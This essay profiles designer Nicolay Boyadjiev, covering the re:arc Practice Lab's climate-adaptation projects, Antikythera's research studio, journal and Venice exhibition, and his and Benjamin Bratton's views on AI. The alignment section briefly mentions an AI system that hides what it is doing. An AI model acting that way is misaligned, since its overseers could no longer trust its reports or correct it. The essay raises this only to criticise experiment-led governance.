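In its first year, the lab worked with 16 studios on 28 planned interventions. Some studios had several sites. Region Austral was improving 5,100 square metres of public space at four places in an informal settlement in Buenos Aires, including 150 square metres of rain gardens to absorb stormwater. When Boyadjiev spoke to Basulto, a quarter of the approved projects were under construction and none was finished.

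By March 2025 he counted more than 30 practices in more than 20 countries, with 22 of them in construction. The projects included a community centre in Ubatuba, Brazil, a botanical garden in Colombia and a "Water Intelligence Hub" in Oaxaca, Mexico. At the lab's maximum of €250,000 each, 30 projects would cost €7.5 million. He did not say how many were complete, and apart from Xolox, it is unclear which projects communities now use.

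It is also unclear when or why the lab ended. In the March 2025 interview Boyadjiev talked about a fourth funding cycle and future plans, but by May he had moved to Antikythera. In 2026 he referred to the "former Practice Lab" when speaking to gigadesignstudio. He says two closures taught him to plan an institution's ending. One was Strelka's and the other was probably the lab's, though he does not say so.

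The lab required every community to decide who would look after its building, but there is no public account of who took over the lab's own unfinished projects or whether any studio built from another studio's blueprint.

Boyadjiev told gigadesignstudio that he and Tenisheva still work together, now at the Zaha Hadid Foundation in London, but he didn't say what they do there. The architect Zaha Hadid set up the foundation in 2013 to preserve and exhibit her work and to support research and learning about modern architecture.

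### New organisations or more awareness

Drawing on the lab, Boyadjiev told gigadesignstudio that many viable community projects for adapting to climate change never happen because they lack an organisation with a suitable way of funding them, not because of their cost, their difficulty or a lack of public awareness. He told Arquine that the process works like a row of dominoes, in which institutions make contracts possible, contracts make working relationships possible, and those relationships produce buildings. By this argument, designers who want different buildings should redesign the whole chain, not only the last piece.

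Xolox supports part of this, because lack of awareness was not the problem there. But the lab supplied both a new kind of contract and a large sum of money, so its projects cannot show which had been missing. The town might have built the same reservoirs with an ordinary grant of the same size. Better evidence would be a foundation that already had money but first funded architects after receiving the lab's templates. Boyadjiev told Basulto that he was circulating the framework among other organisations, but it is not known whether any adopted it.

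"Predatory delay" is a term for the way fossil fuel companies slow change while they continue to profit. Boyadjiev told Basulto that artists and architects who keep restating why climate action matters, when the reasons are already obvious, may be practising a version of it. In 2026 he extended the charge to unnamed institutions that treat "raising awareness" as a substitute for doing anything else. He thought the only thing worse than inaction was "falsely creating the impression that something is being done".

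Re:arc itself ran symposiums and a podcast alongside the lab. Boyadjiev had earlier defended this work, though his tone hardened after he left. He had told Basulto that educators and storytellers were also "climate workers" who could help shift what the public regards as acceptable, and had granted to Hernández Gálvez that there was "surely value" in cultural production.

The climate activist Mikaela Loach argued for public discourse at re:arc's July 2023 events in Copenhagen, where Chan found her talk the best attended of the programme. She said that people have to imagine something better before they can create it. With Jess Mally, she was also developing a re:arc-funded curriculum to help marginalised communities organise for climate justice. The curriculum is a form of public discourse, but its purpose is to give people the means to press for change. Governments control building codes,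 and their flood budgets are far larger than €7.5 million. One successful campaign for a better building code could affect more construction than all the lab's projects.

The lab needed publicity too. Its blueprints were to include films and interviews, and the Xolox reservoirs will lead to others only if politicians hear about them and decide to pay. Boyadjiev's criticism is fair when a funder counts a well-attended panel as climate action, or when an event uses money that could have built something. But he gives no case in which talk displaced practical work, and he would need one to show that talk causes delay. "Predatory" also implies that somebody profits from the delay, which is hard to claim about a course for community organisers.

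Boyadjiev describes civilisation as a conveyor belt carrying carbon from the ground into the atmosphere, and says people should put their effort into reversing it. The reservoirs at Xolox, the lab's best-documented project, benefit the town by keeping a road dry and helping to water fields. They help people live with a damaged water system, but they achieve little by Boyadjiev's measure because they do very little to remove carbon from the air.

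## Antikythera: studio, journal, exhibition and views on AI

Antikythera, where Boyadjiev is now Design Director, is a think tank for the philosophy of technology that Bratton directs. It studies planetary computation, meaning the world's satellites, cables, data centres and sensors treated as a single system. On the Move's *Antikythera*, a 2022 listing for people seeking places abroad, gives climate change as an example of why this system matters to philosophy. Nobody can feel a change in the planet's average temperature. Scientists know about it through sensors, simulations and supercomputers, so computing has changed what people can think about.

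The name comes from a geared device of about 200 BC, found in a shipwreck off the Greek island of Antikythera in 1901. It predicted eclipses and the movements of the planets, and Bratton's group treats it as the first computer. The think tank's main premise is that technology has outrun the ideas people use to understand it, which Bratton had set out in his Strelka manifesto six years earlier.

### Founding, status and titles

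The Berggruen Institute, a non-profit organisation with offices in Los Angeles, Beijing and Venice, started Antikythera in 2022. The media theorist Jussi Parikka, who joined as an affiliate, noted the launch on 7 October in *Antikythera* (2022). The institute said in its press release that it would "incubate" the programme and that it had just spun off another one after four years, so a later departure by Antikythera was possible from the beginning.

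It is unclear how far Antikythera has since separated from the Berggruen Institute. In April 2026 Antikythera still gave the institute as its base, and in June the institute still listed Antikythera among its themes. Also in June, gigadesignstudio described Antikythera as "originally incubated" there. Antikythera now calls itself a research and development institute and has its own investment venture, but there is no sign of a formal split.

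Boyadjiev was involved in Antikythera almost from the start. In November 2022, Berggruen Institute / Antikythera's *Call for researchers* (2022) named him as director of the Studio, the programme's five-month research residency. The associate directors of the whole programme were the technologist Ben Cerveny and the strategist Stephanie Sherman. Boyadjiev was also setting up the Practice Lab in Copenhagen then, and he does not say how he divided his time between the two jobs.

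Boyadjiev had already worked with Bratton on the Studio when he became Design Director in early 2025, so the appointment was less of a change than it looks. Scratching the Surface's *Nicolay Boyadjiev on media and design as inquiry* (2026) presents it as a reunion with Bratton after Strelka.

### The 2023 Studio

The Studio ran from February to June 2023. The call offered 15 to 18 places with no fee, free housing and travel, and $4,000 a month. The stipends alone would have cost $300,000 to $360,000, compared with $90,000 for the 30 students in the first New Normal cohort at Strelka. One Project, an American foundation, supported the programme.

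According to TransArtists' *Berggruen Institute*, a guide to artists' residencies, the Studio built on the Strelka team's phased approach but was not a postgraduate course. Researchers could not bring their own projects. They formed teams and worked on an assigned brief alongside theory seminars and technical workshops. More than 75 affiliated philosophers, scientists and designers were available for talks and short design sessions. The organisers planned to take the group from Los Angeles to Mexico City and Seoul, but Antikythera's *Events* lists Beijing as the third city.

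Antikythera's *2024 Research Studio, CSM, London* lists eight projects from 2023. One of them, *Whole Earth Codec*, proposes a foundation model (a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) for several kinds of ecological data. Just as a language model learns which words tend to go together, an ecological model might learn how a forest's sounds at dawn relate to its soil moisture and its colour from orbit, and then identify a forest where they no longer match.

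Antikythera describes this as a way for the planet to observe itself. But a company or government would have to run the sensors and the model, and it would decide who saw the results. GoogleUrbanism had the same problem, because only Google could count the money that the street was supposed to receive.

Another project, *Vivarium*, was a set of simplified simulated worlds for training and testing AI agents, programs that act on their own towards a goal. Antikythera lists a technical staff member of the AI company Anthropic on both teams. Other researchers from 2023 include a synthetic biologist, a game designer and an adviser to the satellite company Planet Labs.

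The projects are the researchers' work, and Boyadjiev is credited with directing the Studio. He may also have helped write its principles. One of them is to be "pragmatic to the point of being speculative", and in 2026 he described creativity to gigadesignstudio in nearly the same words. He meant that a designer who takes every real constraint seriously and layers them will end up with something strange without trying to. He added that creative work needs ten times more structure than people expect, which fits the Studio's use of assigned briefs.

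### A journal that pairs authors with designers

Antikythera launched its peer-reviewed journal with MIT Press in Venice in May 2025. Antikythera (2025) announced 17 articles by 12 author-designer pairs. Each article is a web page with its own combination of text, images, animation, sound and code, and a shared layer of the site links the articles. The second part of Volume 2025 followed in November.

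The format is most useful when the subject is hard to describe in words. *Latent Spacecraft*, by the linguist Gašper Beguš, the literary scholar Nina Beguš and the design studio Metahaven, deals with an AI model that turns random noise into speech sounds, a few of which happen to be words. Each sound corresponds to a point in a mathematical space inside the model, and Metahaven made a film that drifts through this space as the sounds play, accompanied by handwritten subtitles. A listener can hear that there is no clear border between nonsense and speech.

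In other cases the design contributes less to the argument. Practise, the designer James Goggin's studio, added animated charts and margin notes to chapters of *What Is Intelligence?*, a book by the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas. MIT Press also published the book in print, so readers can evidently follow the argument without the animation.

Antikythera (2025) credits Boyadjiev as Design Editor, one of nine people on the editorial team, with Bratton as editor-in-chief. Outside studios designed the articles, and Channel Studio helped develop the journal. The job title fits his view of design. He told gigadesignstudio that he thinks of design as editing more than making, because the decisions about what to leave out come first and matter most. It is unclear which decisions he made at the journal, such as whether he chose the pairs or could reject a design.

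One of the outside studios was GIGA, which worked on two pieces in the November release. It is very probably the same Giga that interviewed Boyadjiev in June 2026. The interviewer publishes as gigadesignstudio and advertises its own design projects, and Antikythera lists the conversation on its website under "GIGA NEWS ROOM", although neither says outright that they are the same studio. The interview is the fullest account of Boyadjiev's present thinking, but it does not mention any work by Giga for Antikythera. If the two are the same, the interviewer had recently designed for a journal whose design Boyadjiev edits. That may help explain why the interviewer didn't press him on his answers, though it doesn't make them less sincere.

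### The Noocene in Venice

*The Noocene* occupied one floor of Palazzo Diedo, the Berggruen Institute's building in Venice, from May to November 2025, during the city's Architecture Biennale. Another floor held an exhibition on climate by MIT's architecture department. Together they formed *The Next Earth*. Antikythera credits *The Noocene* to Bratton "with Nicolay Boyadjiev", which suggests a secondary role. Smith (2025), a designer who worked on one of the films, names Bratton and two MIT curators for the whole show, but not Boyadjiev.

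The title adapts "noosphere", an older term for the layer of thought that forms on Earth as minds interact. The Noocene is Bratton's name for the period in which that layer remakes the planet. Antikythera's *The Next Earth* presents the period as a paradox, in which intelligence has begun to understand how it evolved just as it has begun to see that its success may destroy the conditions it depends on. Climate science is an example, since the industrial societies that warmed the planet also built the computers used to measure the warming.

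The main exhibit was the Monolith, a moving-image display that recalls the black slab in the film *2001*. It showed a changing grid of clips by more than 50 contributors from Antikythera's archive, overlaid with key concepts. Four newly commissioned films ran in between. The institute described the Monolith as a device for presenting ideas in compressed form and did not want visitors to treat it as a work of art.

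A group at Google contributed experiments in artificial life. The researchers let disordered snippets of code in a very simple programming language interact, without setting a goal or rewarding any particular result. Eventually, pieces of code that could copy themselves appeared, spread and became parts of more complicated ones. Antikythera takes this as evidence that evolution is itself a kind of computation. The experiments show that copying can start without a designer, but the larger claim needs further argument, because few people would conclude that a storm computes just because it can be simulated on a computer.

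### What design does for philosophy

Boyadjiev told gigadesignstudio that design at Antikythera is a way of doing research, not a service that makes philosophy look good. He believes that people or accidents of history put together everything around us, so all of it could be arranged differently. A designer's skill is to imagine these other arrangements in enough detail for people to argue about them. He counts briefs, diagrams, scenarios and thought experiments as design, and calls them "idea-technology", a term he had already used for GoogleUrbanism. The films and web pages deliver the ideas, like the sugar coating on a child's pill.

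Boyadjiev has given different accounts of how far this work is philosophy. In April 2026 he told Scratching the Surface that at Antikythera design becomes a way of doing philosophy, and philosophy a way of doing design. In June he said design did not pretend to make any "purely technical or philosophical contributions" and worked in culture instead. The two statements are compatible if design helps to form ideas that philosophers then have to defend. The metaphor of design as the coating on a pill fits less well, because it implies that the ideas are finished before design begins.

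Boyadjiev's most distinctive claim is that a designer can benefit when people misunderstand an idea in a useful way, whereas a philosopher fails if readers do not grasp the argument. He gives no example, but GoogleUrbanism is one. People who mistook it for a plan to pay phone users still came away thinking that Google owes somebody something for the attention it collects in public, which was most of the project's point.

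Vivid presentation can work as well for a bad idea as for a good one, an objection Boyadjiev partly concedes. He had long held that a broken idea can keep circulating, and in June 2026 he added that it may spread even better than a sound one because it is stickier and easier to picture. He still defended putting concepts into circulation, saying the purpose is to have them "tested and contested" instead of leaving them on the page of an essay.

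But an idea's spread is no evidence in its favour, since by his own account the stickiest idea may be the broken one. Someone has to look for its faults, and his view of audiences makes that harder. He told gigadesignstudio that an institution should begin with a question precise enough to make people uncomfortable, and let an audience gather around it. He values the "density of fit" between the work and the people who follow it above their number. Such people will understand the work well, but because they chose to follow it, they are unlikely to be its harshest critics.

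He has the beginnings of an answer, since he also said that a good question is precise enough to be falsifiable and that an idea nobody can disagree with is only a slogan. For *The Noocene*, this would mean stating what discovery would show that intelligence is not a planetary process. The journal's peer review may also catch some errors, but a reviewer who checks an argument may not notice what a film suggests to people who never read the text.

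Misunderstanding is also more harmful in some subjects than in others. Nobody came to harm by thinking that GoogleUrbanism would pay them. But Antikythera's audience includes people who build AI systems, and someone who hears that intelligence belongs to the planet and not to individuals could conclude that no company is responsible for what its system does. Boyadjiev does not argue this, but he welcomes misreadings and cannot choose which ones people make.

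### What he says about AI

In April 2026 Boyadjiev told Scratching the Surface that AI was like an industrial revolution that had arrived before its thermodynamics. He said the machine works, but people are still scrambling for theories of the kinds of intelligence, agency, selfhood and society it produces. Steam engines did come before the theory. Thomas Newcomen's was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not explain what limits the work an engine can get from heat until 1824.

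The comparison also sets a high standard. Carnot's theory put a limit on the efficiency of any heat engine, and engineers could check it against real ones. Antikythera's concepts mostly name situations rather than predict measurements. They might still be useful at an early stage, just as distinguishing heat from temperature helped scientists long before Carnot. A new vocabulary helps if it leads somebody to measure something, and it is too soon to know whether this one will.

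He also explained the institute's view that intelligence is a social and "planetary" phenomenon rather than a property of individual brains. In this view, it grows as genes, bodies, languages and machines build on one another. A child doing long division, for example, uses a method and notation that earlier generations developed. This is a convincing account of where abilities come from, but a weaker argument that individuals don't have intelligence, because two children with the same lessons can differ greatly in what they do with them.

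From this he concluded that better scores on technical tests mattered less at this point than new kinds of organisation for producing knowledge around AI. He had made the same diagnosis of climate architecture at the Practice Lab, where he could point to towns that wanted to build but had nobody to fund them. He has not yet described a comparable case in AI, in which the lack of a particular organisation is holding something up.

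His remarks to gigadesignstudio two months later were more tentative. He was reading *The Accursed Share* by the French writer Georges Bataille, who argued that the sun gives living things far more energy than they can use, and that societies must spend the surplus either gloriously, on art and ritual, or catastrophically, on war. Boyadjiev sensed a parallel with a surplus of "cognition" that AI may release over the next decade, when artificial minds could outnumber human ones a hundred or a thousand to one. He said he had no "particularly deep insights on this yet" and was only halfway through the book.

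The lower figure is close to one Bratton uses. In *Agentworld Brief* (2026), he asked readers to imagine 8 billion human minds alongside 800 billion or a trillion artificial ones, which is 100 to 125 per person. Boyadjiev does not say where his numbers come from.

The parallel with Bataille fails in one respect, because sunlight arrives whether or not anyone wants it, while somebody has to buy the chips and electricity for every artificial mind and can decide to run fewer. A surplus of AI would result from investment choices, so nothing forces people to squander it. Boyadjiev came close to this point when he quoted a friend's view that AI is a luxury people mistake for a way to save effort.

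He was surer about taste. In early 2026, technology writers argued that taste would become the scarce and valuable skill once AI could produce everything else. He thought this argument mostly gave people who already had power and status a new excuse for having them.

### Alignment and risk

Bratton has said much more about AI than Boyadjiev has, and readers could easily attribute his views to both of them. On 28 June 2023, as the Studio was ending, Bratton gave a lecture in London called "After Alignment", which Berggruen Institute's *Antikythera* lists under his name alone. Alignment usually means making AI systems do what people intend. According to Antikythera, the lecture covered the limits of mainstream AI ethics, the use of AI in science, and the case for a planetary model of machine intelligence as a guide to geopolitics.

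By 2026 this position had a name, "bidirectional alignment". Antikythera's *The Singularity will not be Singular + The Stack Decade*, on Bratton's lectures that March, argues that AI improves much faster than society changes, and that society should adapt along with the machines instead of locking them down. Antikythera's *Diffusion*, an unsigned statement for the new investment venture, adds that bottom-up experiments will steer this adaptation better than top-down rules, though it accepts that some prohibitions may be necessary. In his brief, Bratton gives a low "P(doom)", shorthand for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity.

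Learning by experiment works for mistakes that people can notice and reverse, such as a school using a chatbot that teaches badly. It offers little protection against an AI system that hides what it is doing or a failure too large to recover from, which are the cases that most people who work on alignment worry about. The venture also plans to direct money into AI projects, which gives the institute a financial reason to prefer light rules.

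Boyadjiev has made no known statement on technical alignment, catastrophic risk or AI regulation. In June 2026 he predicted that reactions to AI would include "doomerisms" and "re-enchantments", mocking pessimists and enthusiasts alike. He also complained about "design moratoriums", but he was referring to cultural institutions that issue declarations before they do any work, so the remark is not evidence that he would support or oppose a pause in AI development.

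He has since worked on the subject more directly. By November 2026, Antikythera listed under his name a working unit called *Universal Basic Agency*, which experiments with AI agents and with ways for people and machines to coordinate.
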